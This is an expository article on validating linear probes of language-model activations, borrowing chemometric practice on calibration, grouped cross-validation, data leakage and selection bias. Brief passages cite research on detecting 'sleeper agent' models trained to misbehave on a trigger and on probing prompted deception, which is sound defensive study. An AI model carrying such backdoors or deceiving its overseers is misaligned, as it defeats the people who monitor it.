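# Validating linear probes in neural networks with methods from chemometrics

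## Spectra, activations and the linear models fitted to them

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations, while the network stays unchanged. The property may be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or, in much recent work, whether a statement is true. According to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on two image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell later applied the technique to truthfulness in language models. Probes often score well, but it is much less settled what one can conclude from a good score.

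Chemometrics is the statistics of chemical measurement, especially of predicting what a sample contains from its spectrum. Its standard tool, the calibration model, is a weighted sum of the light absorbed at several hundred wavelengths, and chemists often have only a hundred or so samples from which to estimate the weights. A probe is a weighted sum of several thousand activations, often fitted to no more examples than that. The two models have the same mathematical form, and a probe can look better than it is for many of the same reasons as a calibration model.

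### What a near-infrared spectrum contains

A near-infrared spectrometer shines light of about 780 to 2,500 nanometres through a sample or off its surface and records how much the sample absorbs at each wavelength. The absorption comes mostly from bonds between hydrogen and carbon, oxygen or nitrogen. *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety* (Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti, 2026) lists one O–H band near 1,450 nm, another around 1,900–1,950 nm and the N–H bands at 2,050–2,180 nm. These are overtones, which are harmonics of vibrations whose main bands lie at longer wavelengths, and combination bands, which arise when light excites two vibrations at once. Both are weaker than the main bands and overlap more.

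The Beer–Lambert law, A = εcl, relates a spectrum to concentration. A is the absorbance at one wavelength, c the concentration of the compound, l the length of the light's path through the sample, and ε a constant for how strongly the compound absorbs at that wavelength. Under ideal conditions, doubling the concentration doubles the absorbance, which is a physical reason to expect a linear model to work. For real samples, Roger, Mallet and Marini (2022), in *Preprocessing NIR Spectra for Aquaphotomics*, write the measured absorbance as the ideal one multiplied by a factor k, plus a baseline, plus random noise. Scattering causes both the factor and the baseline, because it lengthens the light's path and makes some photons miss the detector, which the instrument then counts as absorbed.

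Collinearity, or strong correlation among the input variables, makes such data awkward to model because many different weightings predict about equally well. One of the data sets that Roger and colleagues use contains 187 olive oils measured at 612 wavelengths, 2 nm apart. An absorption band is far wider than 2 nm, so neighbouring readings rise and fall together, and a change in scattering moves nearly all the readings at once. The 612 readings therefore carry far fewer than 612 independent pieces of information. *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models* (2022) points out that three wavelengths are enough in principle for a mixture of three compounds with overlapping peaks in a solvent that absorbs nothing. The difficulty is that many different sets of three would work. In ordinary regression, adding or dropping one of a group of correlated variables can change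 the size of the other coefficients and even their sign.

Samples are few because the concentration in each one must be measured separately in a laboratory, using what is called the reference method. For water, this may be Karl Fischer titration, the example in *Wafer-Level Vacuum-Packaged Translatory MEMS Actuator with Large Stroke for NIR-FT Spectrometers*. In glue production, the reference value may not be available for seven days. A widely used benchmark on diesel fuel has 401 wavelengths, with 116 samples for building the model and 115 for testing it.

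### What a layer's activations contain

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, the layer's activations. Truth probes usually take the list at the final token, because the computation there can draw on all the preceding text. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used data of a typical shape. It ran 85 prompts through Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, and kept 2,560 activations per prompt at each of 35 depths (the input embedding and the 34 layers). It then trained a separate logistic regression at every depth, with an L2 penalty (C = 0.1).

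Suppose a researcher writes 100 statements, five true and five false on each of ten topics such as capital cities, chemical elements and animals. A network with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer processes each statement, and the researcher stores the activations at the final token. This gives 32 tables, one per layer, each with 100 rows and 4,096 columns. Each statement therefore has 131,072 activations, from which the researcher wants to predict whether it is true.

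Probe training with L2-penalised logistic regression means finding the weights b and the constant b₀ that minimise

½‖b‖² + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(xᵢ·b + b₀)))

where xᵢ is the activation vector of statement i, and yᵢ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A term of the sum is small when the score xᵢ·b + b₀ has the right sign and is large. The term ‖b‖², the sum of the squared weights, is the penalty, and it holds the weights down; a smaller C makes it bite harder. Details vary from study to study. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) the researchers subtract the mean from the activations and drop the constant, so that the probe reduces to a direction through the origin.

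The other common method needs no optimisation. The probe's direction is the difference of class means, which is the average activation vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Probing papers often call the result a mass-mean probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (another linear classifier) were the most accurate, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well. Small neural networks did worse, although they are more flexible.

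### The same equation, with too many unknowns

Both problems have the form

y = Xb + e

Each row of X is a sample, each column is a variable, b contains one weight per variable, and e is the part of y that the weighted sums don't explain. In y, a chemist puts concentrations and a prober puts class labels of +1 or −1. According to *Review of Variable Selection Methods for Discriminant-Type Problems in Chemometrics* (2022), the content of y is the only meaningful difference between regression and classification of this kind. Logistic regression adds a curve that turns Xb into a probability, but the predicted class still depends only on whether the weighted sum is above or below a threshold.

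The textbook least-squares solution is b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where X′ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. With more variables than samples the inverse does not exist, and there are infinitely many solutions. It is worth seeing how bad this is. Take one layer of the invented example, and suppose that no statement's activation vector is an exact weighted sum of the other 99, which is nearly certain when the vectors have 4,096 coordinates in which to differ. Then the 100 × 100 matrix XX′ does have an inverse, and the researcher can choose

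b = X′(XX′)⁻¹y, which gives Xb = XX′(XX′)⁻¹y = y

The fit is perfect, but the derivation never uses the fact that y records truth. The fit would be just as perfect if y were 100 coin tosses, or any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so a perfect score on the training statements carries no information about truth. The vector b is also not unique, because adding any vector v with Xv = 0 leaves every fitted value unchanged, and such vectors form a space of 3,996 dimensions.

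In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned two labels to random points and raised the ratio of features to samples from 0.5 to 200. Once there were at least twice as many features as samples, their linear method separated the two groups perfectly. On points left out of the fitting, its error rates in the four settings were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

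A penalty picks out one of the many solutions but does not prevent the probe from fitting arbitrary labels. Suppose the researcher standardises the activations (rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1) and the 100 vectors turn out nearly orthogonal, as random vectors of this length would be. With C = 0.1, a statement's score m in the direction of its own label then satisfies m = 0.1 × 4,096 / (1 + eᵐ), so m is about 4.5, and the probe gives every training statement its assigned label with a probability of about 99%, whatever the labels are. Real activation vectors overlap more than random ones, so the fit to arbitrary labels would be looser, by an amount that depends on the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of which features drive a model's answers, leaves an unpenalised logistic probe out of its main experiments because the features the probe relies on are not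 uniquely determined until someone fixes a penalty.

### One PLS component, step by step

Chemists usually handle this problem with partial least squares (PLS), which replaces the many variables with a few weighted sums of them, each chosen for its covariance with y. Wold, Sjöström and Eriksson (2001), in *PLS-regression*, recommend it for data with many noisy and collinear variables, and spectra fit that description. The steps below follow the algorithm in *Dual-sPLS* (Alsouki, Duval and colleagues, 2023). The made-up example has three samples, with 10, 12 and 14% water, and four wavelengths. Every row is centred, meaning that its mean has already been subtracted.

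| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water content (y) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbance at 1,430 nm | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbance at 1,440 nm | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbance at 1,450 nm | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbance at 1,210 nm | 1 | −2 | 1 |

We first multiply each wavelength's readings by the water contents and add up the products. This gives X′y = (4, 8, 8, 0), because the three wavelengths in the water band vary with y and the one at 1,210 nm does not. Dividing this vector by its length, 12, gives the weights w = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0). We then use the weights to reduce each spectrum to a single number, its score on the component. The scores are t = Xw = (−3, 0, 3). Regressing y on t gives a slope of q = y′t / t′t = 12/18 = 2/3, and the predictions qt are −2, 0 and 2, which match y exactly. In terms of the original wavelengths, the model is b = qw = (2/9, 4/9, 4/9, 0).

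The last step, deflation, subtracts from every column of X the part that t accounts for. Here that leaves only the 1,210 nm readings, and no part of y is left to explain, so the procedure stops. With real spectra, part of y remains unexplained, and repeating the steps on what is left gives a second component, uncorrelated with the first, then a third.

The weights (0, 3, −2, 0) also predict all three samples exactly, since 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. But if noise raises the 1,440 nm reading of a new sample by 0.3, the prediction from these weights changes by 0.9 percentage points of water, while the PLS model's changes by 0.13. PLS spreads the weight over wavelengths that vary together, whereas an unrestricted fit can give them large weights of opposite sign.

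The first PLS component has the same direction as the mass-mean probe. In the invented example, y is +1 for 50 statements and −1 for the other 50, so X′y is the sum of the true statements' vectors minus the sum of the false ones', or 50 times the difference of the class means. Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, show the corresponding result for PLS-DA, the version of PLS for classification. With two classes of equal size, a one-component model gives the same classifications as assigning each sample to the nearer class mean, and a model with all the components gives the same classifications as linear discriminant analysis, an older method that also takes account of correlations within the classes. The number of components thus controls how closely the model can fit the training data.

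*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses PLS to predict the quantities a language model expresses about an entity from its activations for that entity. PLS found a small set of predictive components, whereas regression on principal components, which follow the directions of greatest variance without regard to y, did not. This is not a reason to give up logistic regression for PLS, however. Brereton and Lloyd conclude that PLS-DA has no significant advantage over traditional methods for classification and is "an algorithm full of dangers". The experience chemometrics has in checking such models is more useful to borrow than PLS itself.

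### Training, validation and test data

Every check starts from keeping some data back. Training data determine the weights. Validation data serve to compare versions of the model that differ in some setting, such as the penalty, the number of PLS components or the layer. Test data take part in neither job, and the researcher uses them once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model predicts. (Chemists call the training data the calibration set.)

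Splitting 100 statements into three sets leaves each set small, so researchers often use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the statements into five groups of 20, trains a probe on four groups, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. The cross-validated score is the accuracy over all 100 predictions. The five probes differ slightly from one another and from the final probe the researcher would train on all 100 statements, so the score describes the training procedure more than any single set of weights. When y is a quantity, the usual measure is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. Chemists call it RMSECV when it comes from cross-validation and RMSEP when it comes from a separate test set.

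*ResNet Model Automatically Extracts and Identifies FT-NIR Features for Geographical Traceability* divides 202 plant samples into 141 for training and 61 for testing. It follows the usual order, choosing the number of PLS components by seven-fold cross-validation on the training samples and then evaluating the model on the test samples. The cross-validation error for the chosen number of components would have been too optimistic as a final result, because the lowest of many noisy error estimates is partly low by luck. Double cross-validation removes this bias by making every choice in an inner loop.

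### Four claims that a probe may have to support

Suppose the probe at layer 15 of the invented example classifies 90 of the 100 statements correctly in cross-validation. The researcher might conclude that truth can be decoded from layer 15; that it is located there, perhaps in some twenty neurons; that the network uses this information when it produces its answers; or that the probe will work on statements unlike the hundred in the study. These claims need different evidence, and the 90% accuracy bears directly only on the first.

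Decodability is a modest claim because it concerns only the activations and the labels. A score clearly above chance on held-out statements supports it, provided the score reflects the activations and not the probe's own capacity to learn. Control tasks with random labels check for the latter. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a linear probe tests only for information in linear form, so a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

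Researchers use probes to locate properties within a network, which implies that a property is less available elsewhere. Inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful, trains one probe per attention head (a component within a layer) and changes only the heads whose probes score best on validation data. But a high score at one layer doesn't show where a property is if every layer scores as high. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activations of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, separated the study's tasks at every layer. A probe restricted to a single direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15, but only interventions singled out layer 5, where changing the activations had the largest effect. Claims about individual neurons are even harder to support, because collinearity leaves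 a probe's weights loosely determined.

Whether the network uses the information is a causal question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Amnesic probing tests for use by replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes its component along the probe's direction w, and then measuring whether the network's output changes. A large change is evidence of use, although the removal may also damage other information. No change is only weak evidence against use, because the network may hold a second copy of the information.

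Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed even on negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) collects figures from Marks and Tegmark's study of truth in Llama 2 that show how much transfer can vary. Mass-mean probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the probe scored 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 13-billion one. A score of 7% on a two-way choice means that the probe consistently detected something whose relation to truth was reversed in the new data.

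Not every purpose requires all four claims. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector is a difference of means over a few question-and-answer pairs that contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet it identified the triggered cases with an AUROC (the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one) above 0.99. Such a detector has to decode the property and keep working on new inputs, but the network itself need not use the direction.

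### Where the comparison is weak

Activations carry no instrument noise. Running the same statement through the same network twice gives the same activations apart from rounding, whereas two scans of one flour sample differ. Smoothing and baseline correction, which make up much of chemometric preprocessing, therefore have nothing to correct in a network. The unwanted variation in probing comes from the wording, length and topic of the statements, and a probe can exploit these differences more easily because there is no noise.

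Neurons also have no natural order, so activation 1,450 has no special relation to activation 1,451. In a spectrum, the wavelengths on either side of 1,450, at 1,448 and 1,452, respond to the same bond, and chemists use this by selecting windows of adjacent variables. An activation also has no counterpart in another network. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers comparing separately trained networks look for similarity only up to a reordering, a rotation or some other linear transformation. Activations are still collinear, but for a different reason than spectra. With 100 statements, each of the 4,096 columns is an exact weighted sum of at most 100 others, because a column has only 100 entries.

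Labelled data are easier to obtain for networks than for spectra. A prober can generate thousands of statements from templates in an afternoon, while the glue chemist waits a week for one reference value. If the prober has more statements than activations per statement, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed. However, statements from one template are so similar that a thousand of them may be no more informative than a much smaller number of varied ones.

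The largest advantage of working with networks is that researchers can alter a layer's activations and observe the consequences, because the next layer computes with them. A chemist can add water to a sample and watch the spectrum change, but editing the recorded absorbance at 1,450 nm does nothing to the sample. Because chemometrics has no equivalent intervention, its safeguards offer little help in determining whether a network uses the information a probe finds.

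Researchers who train probes lack the kind of reference measurement that chemists have. *NIR Analysis of Intact Grape Berries* observes that near-infrared measurement is secondary and its accuracy depends on that of the primary method, but the primary method does measure the water in the same sample. The label "true" describes the world, not the network. A statement about the melting point of gallium is true or false even if nothing in the network's training covered it, so when the probe gets it wrong, the fault may lie with the probe or with the network's missing information. A chemist can also record the spectrum of pure water and check whether a model's large weights fall on water's absorption bands, but nobody can record the activations of pure truth to check a probe in the same way. The Beer–Lambert law gives a reason to expect a linear relationship in spectra, while the idea that networks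 represent concepts as directions in activation space is a hypothesis, and probes are part of the evidence for it.

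## Splitting the data into training and test sets

In the invented example, the probe at layer 15 classified 90 of 100 statements correctly in five-fold cross-validation. If the researcher formed the folds at random, the training data included, on average, about seven of the nine other statements on the same topic as each test statement. The 90% then estimates the probe's accuracy on new statements about topics it was trained on. If each fold had consisted of two whole topics, the same 90% would estimate its accuracy on new topics, which is usually the more interesting claim.

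The split therefore determines what counts as new. In chemometrics, the test data may contain a new measurement of a known sample, a new sample of a known variety, a new variety or a new harvest year. In probing, they may contain another token from a known text, a paraphrase, a new statement from a known template or a new topic. Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, accept a random split only when the samples do not fall into groups that affect the results. In their example of soil from ten sites, a random 70/30 split may give a low error for organic carbon, but the model has then been trained on samples from every site. If the model is to be used at other sites, they suggest building it on seven sites, with cross-validation across those sites, and predicting the other three.

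### The oat-flour experiment

Westad and Marini show how much this matters with near-infrared spectra of 166 oat flours, each measured twice. The flours came from 12 varieties and three harvests, 2006 to 2008. The same data gave quite different errors depending on what the authors held out:

| Held-out data | PLS components | RMSECV | RMSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spectra, in 20-fold cross-validation | 10 | 0.40 | – |
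| Random spectra, as a test set | 8 | – | 0.44 |
| Second measurement of the same flours | 8 | 0.37 | – |
| Whole flours | 8 | 0.44 | – |
| Three varieties, after cross-validation across the other nine | 7 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| The 2008 harvest, after random cross-validation on 2006–2007 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| The 2008 harvest, after cross-validation across 2006 and 2007 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Some figures differ between the tutorial's text and its table, and the ones above follow the text. The table swaps the across-year pair (0.63 and 0.60), gives 0.41 for random cross-validation, and lists 0.44 as the cross-validation error for the varieties, whereas the text gives 0.44 as the leave-one-out error.

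Random cross-validation on the 2006 and 2007 harvests gave an error of 0.40, but the error on the 2008 harvest was about 0.6. Cross-validation across years, which means building a model on 2006 to predict 2007 and the reverse, gave 0.60. Its agreement with the 2008 error is impressive because 2008 was an unusual year, with all but one of its samples outside the critical limit of Hotelling's T², a measure of how far a spectrum is from the centre of the calibration data. However, this result comes from one pair of harvests and one test year, so some of the agreement may be luck.

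The split also affected the number of components in the model. Random cross-validation selected seven and across-year cross-validation selected five, and the five-component model predicted the 2008 flours better, with an error of 0.63 rather than 0.78. The two extra components presumably described features that flours from the same year shared but that did not carry over to other years. A more realistic split can therefore improve the model as well as the estimate of its error.

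Westad and Marini also warn against splitting spectra at random because the two measurements of one flour can end up in different sets. For about 63% of the spectra in their random test set, the other measurement of the same flour would have been in the calibration set. But their figures show little harm from this, since the error was 0.44 both with the random test set and when they held out whole flours. The comparison is not quite fair because they averaged the two measurements in the second case, which removes some noise. The problems in these data came from varieties and years.

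### Kennard-Stone and Duplex

A random split of a small data set can be unrepresentative by chance. In Westad and Marini's experience, the split must be repeated at least 30 times before the results become stable. Alternatively, an algorithm can pick the samples. The Kennard-Stone algorithm, from 1969, first puts the two samples that are farthest apart into the training set. It then repeatedly adds the sample that is farthest from its nearest training sample, until the training set is full. The remaining samples form the test set.

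Suppose a chemist has six samples that differ in only one respect, with values 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and wants four for training. Kennard-Stone begins with 0 and 12. It then picks 5, which is farthest from its nearest training sample, at a distance of 5, and then 8. That leaves 2 and 3 for the test set. Both lie between training samples and neither is unusual, so the test error will probably be lower than the error on a fresh batch of samples. The same thing happened with the tutorial's 654 pharmaceutical tablets. Their spectra form two clusters, and Kennard-Stone left no tablet from the second cluster for the test set.

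Kennard proposed Duplex as a correction to Kennard-Stone. It starts the same way, but puts the next most distant pair into the test set and then adds samples to each set in turn. In the example, 2 and 8 go to the test set, and 3 and 5 complete the training set. The test samples now cover a range of 6 instead of 1. Westad and Marini recommend Duplex for most purposes, and Kennard-Stone when the chemist suspects outliers and wants them all in the training set of a robust method.

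Kennard-Stone and Duplex both tend to separate near-identical samples, a weakness that matters more for probes than for most spectra. Suppose the chemist had measured each of the six samples twice. Once Kennard-Stone has put one measurement of a sample into the training set, the other is at almost zero distance from that set, so it is among the last to be chosen and probably ends up in the test set. Duplex separates the repeated measurements immediately. It puts the first measurements at 0 and 12 into the training set, then puts the most distant remaining pair, the second measurements at 0 and 12, into the test set. Either algorithm would separate the activations of paraphrases in the same way. It is safer to average repeated measurements first, or to let the algorithm choose among whole groups of related samples.

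### Leakage between related examples

Probing datasets contain many related examples, because researchers fill templates, reword prompts and sample several answers to the same question. Since activations have no instrument noise, some of these examples have identical activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment with two models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. The probe should have performed no better than chance, but its AUROC was close to 1.0. Ordinary cross-validation had put identical activation vectors into both the training and held-out folds, and the leak disappeared once the researchers kept each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

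Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a logistic probe on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect whether a passage contradicts what the model has memorised. The data consist of pairs of nearly identical texts, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the data by row, the probe at layer 8 was right on 24.4% of the held-out rows. Keeping both rows of a pair on the same side of the split raised this to 56%. A probe that has memorised a training row will give the same label to its near-copy in the test set, which always has the opposite label.

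*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which corrects its own first version, reports both effects. The data are pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person preferred. One linear probe used the difference Δ between the activations for the preferred and the rejected reply. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other, and Kirin first split the rows at random. The probe has no constant term, so w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), and if it classifies one row of a pair correctly in training, it also classifies the other row correctly in the test set. It scored 84.5% with this split and 61.5% with a split by pair. The 23-point difference does not measure the leak alone, because the first figure came from only 1,000 examples and no record survives of how the inputs were truncated. A second probe, which labelled one reply at a time,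 originally scored 21.75%, because 74% of its test replies had their partner, with the opposite label, in the training data. Kirin took that low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has since withdrawn it. With a split by pair, this probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

Relatives with the same label are harder to spot because the leak only raises the probe's score. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and compared a split by answer with a split by question. A split by answer tests a detector on questions it was trained on, and they show that this overlap can inflate its score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a probe to detect whether the prompt had instructed the model to be honest or deceptive. The probe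 scored 0.989–1.000 when every test row shared an episode with training rows, and 0.66–0.95 when whole episodes and wordings were held out. Jayabahu points out that the second probe also had less training data, with 1,260 rows instead of 2,100 and three wordings instead of five, so overlap may explain only part of the drop.

Tokens from the same text are also related. A probe for parts of speech takes many rows from one sentence, and their activations all depend on the same words. The best evidence of how this can distort results comes from a different use of linear regression, predicting brain recordings from a language model's activations. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined such regressions for GPT2-XL. Earlier studies had shuffled the data before splitting it, so parts of the same passage were in both the training and test sets. With this kind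 of split, features that encoded only which passage an item came from, and which items were near each other within it, predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL's activations did. Shuffling also largely reversed the ranking of the layers, so a researcher trying to locate the information in the network would have picked the wrong ones. In the two experiments, the layers' scores with shuffled data correlated at −0.93 and −0.76 with their scores when the researchers held out contiguous blocks.

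Holding out contiguous blocks still puts neighbouring samples in different sets at the block boundaries. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for these regressions, can also trim the samples next to each boundary. Scores were highest with shuffling, lower with contiguous blocks and lowest with trimming. Some near-infrared studies of blood glucose had the same problem because they randomly split spectra taken minutes apart between the training and test sets. For a probe on tokens, the simplest solution is to put all the tokens from each text in the same set.

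### Grouped cross-validation

The general remedy is grouped cross-validation. The researcher labels each row with its group, such as its question, text or topic, and assigns each group as a whole to one fold. Kirin adds a quick check that no group appears on both sides of the split.

Grouping does not always change the result much. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT and made the model continue from there. They trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. One question could supply up to 15 continuations, which left plenty of room for leakage, but grouping by question changed accuracy by less than two points on every task. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in reasoning, grouped and ungrouped AUROC differed by at most 0.003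 on all five models.

Grouping probably mattered much more for Yen than for Jia and Mu partly because Yen's probe could memorise its training rows more easily. Jia and Mu had 2,000 rows and compressed 10,752 activations into 128 principal components, too few for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels. Yen had fewer rows than activations, so a linear probe could fit any labels. Yen's pairs were also nearly identical and had opposite labels by design, whereas continuations of one question differ in their text and need not share a label. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, detection was nearly perfect even with grouping, so leakage could hardly have raised it. But this explanation is incomplete, because Jia and Mu also trained a small neural network on the same components, and grouping changed its accuracy by less than two points too, even though it is far more flexible than a linear probe. Since it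 is hard to tell in advance whether a data set leaks, it is worth running both splits, which takes little extra compute.

A score from grouped folds shows only how well a probe generalizes across the kind of groups that were held out. Jia and Mu conclude that their probes do not rely on peculiarities of single questions, and the small difference supports that. But their folds mixed questions from the same three benchmarks. When they checked one of the probes against human labels, it beat the trivial guess by 21 points on the general-knowledge benchmark, tied with it on school mathematics and fell 6 points short on hard reasoning tasks. They attribute the shortfall to too much mathematics in the training data.

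*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, states that a study can support a claim about a new hospital only if it held out whole hospitals. Some probing studies hold out whole categories of data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one of eight types of social scenario at a time, with all its variants. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trains on four types of error and tests on the fifth.

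Groups can cross one another, and keeping crossed groups separate leaves some of the data unused. Suppose the 100 statements came from five templates, each used twice per topic. If each fold consists of whole topics, every template still appears in both the training and test sets. To test on new topics and a new template at once, the researcher could hold out two topics and one template. The test set is then the four statements that have both a held-out topic and the held-out template, and the training set is the 64 that have neither. The researcher has to leave the remaining 32 out of that round because they share a topic or a template with the test statements.

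### How many independent statements there are

Grouping removes the bias due to related examples, but the score is still less precise than it would be with the same number of independent statements. Suppose the researcher has used whole topics as folds and again finds an accuracy of 90%. If the probe has trouble with chemical elements, it will probably get several of those ten statements wrong, and each additional mistake adds little new information.

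Let p be the accuracy, m the number of statements per topic and ρ the correlation, within a topic, in whether the probe is right. Each result has variance p(1 − p). Two results from the same topic have covariance ρp(1 − p), and two from different topics have none. Since every statement has m − 1 topic-mates, the variance of the accuracy over n statements is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With ten statements per topic and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 statements carry as much information as 100/3.7, or about 27, independent ones. At the same correlation, if a probe with 90% accuracy gets one statement wrong, its chance of getting another statement from that topic right falls to 63%.

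If the statements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 84% to 96%. Multiplying the standard error by √3.7 gives 5.8 points and an interval from 79% to 101%, whose upper end is impossible. The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 100%. It runs from 83% to 94% for 100 independent statements, and from 73% to 97% for the effective sample size of 27 (100/3.7). The probe is still clearly better than chance, but the researcher can no longer say with much confidence that its true accuracy is above 80%.

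Adding more statements on the same ten topics would barely help. With 100 statements on each topic, the design effect is 30.7, so the 1,000 statements are worth about 33 independent ones. Adding even more could not raise this above 10/0.3, which is also about 33. Spreading the original 100 statements over 50 topics, two on each, would make them worth 77. A researcher who can easily generate text should therefore add new topics.

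Nobody knows ρ beforehand, and ten topics are too few to estimate it well. A bootstrap over groups does not require a value for ρ. The researcher draws ten topics at random from the original ten, with replacement, so that some can occur more than once and others not at all, and computes the accuracy on all their statements. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these accuracies serves as the confidence interval. Kirin's companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), resamples questions rather than answers in this way, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) resamples each prompt together with all its responses. With only ten topics, the interval is rough and tends to be somewhat too narrow.

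The correction matters less when the groups are small. Yen's main comparison included 67 positive cases about 63 people, so few cases shared a person. Resampling people gave an AUC interval of 0.866 to 0.939, and resampling single cases gave 0.863 to 0.940.

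## Choosing layers, neurons and settings without inflating the score

In the invented example, the researcher trained a probe at each of the network's 32 layers and reported layer 15 only because it scored highest. As with the number of PLS components, the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck. Statisticians call this inflation selection bias. It also arises when choosing neurons, token positions and penalties, and splitting the data by topic does not prevent it.

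### The best of 32 layers

Suppose that no layer contains any information about truth, so that each probe's 100 cross-validated predictions are no better than coin tosses. The accuracy at one layer then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected accuracy at the best layer is

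50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%

If the researcher had fixed the layer in advance, the probe would get 60 or more predictions right by chance only about 3% of the time. With 32 independent layers, at least one would do so by chance about 60% of the time.

Scores from different layers of a language model are correlated because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. Most of what is present at layer 15 is still present at layer 16, so probes on the two layers make many of the same mistakes. Let c be the correlation between the scores of any two layers. Each score then has a part that all layers share and a part of its own, and the standard deviation of the layer's own part is 5√(1 − c) points. Only the layers' own parts affect which layer scores best, so the expected best score is 50% + 2.07 × 5√(1 − c)%. That is 57% for a correlation of 0.5 and 53% for a correlation of 0.9. The shared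 part can still raise or lower all 32 scores together, but a confidence interval covers this ordinary sampling error.

The same bias occurs when the layers do contain the information. If all 32 probes had a true accuracy of 90% and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 96%. A plot of accuracy against depth would show a peak even though no layer was better than any other.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded selection

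Chemists face a larger version of this choice when they select wavelengths of a spectrum, as do geneticists when they select genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, distinguish two approaches. A filter ranks the variables by a criterion that does not involve the model, such as the difference between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. A wrapper trains the model on many subsets of variables and keeps the subset that predicts best. Forward selection, a simple wrapper, starts with the best single variable and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the cross-validation error.

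Later authors often add embedded selection, in which fitting the model also makes the selection. For example, a logistic probe can be fitted with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, instead of a penalty on the sum of their squares. The fit then sets many weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights are selected.

Filters are quick, but with collinear variables they may return ten near-copies of one signal, and they miss variables that are useful only in combination. Wrappers can find combinations, but there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten neurons out of 4,096, and the longer the search, the more likely it is to find a subset that scores well by chance. *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods* (Reunanen, 2003) shows that computationally intensive searches can overfit the cross-validation scores that guide them.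 When this happens, the scores are unreliable for comparing selection methods, so Reunanen recommends using independent test sets instead.

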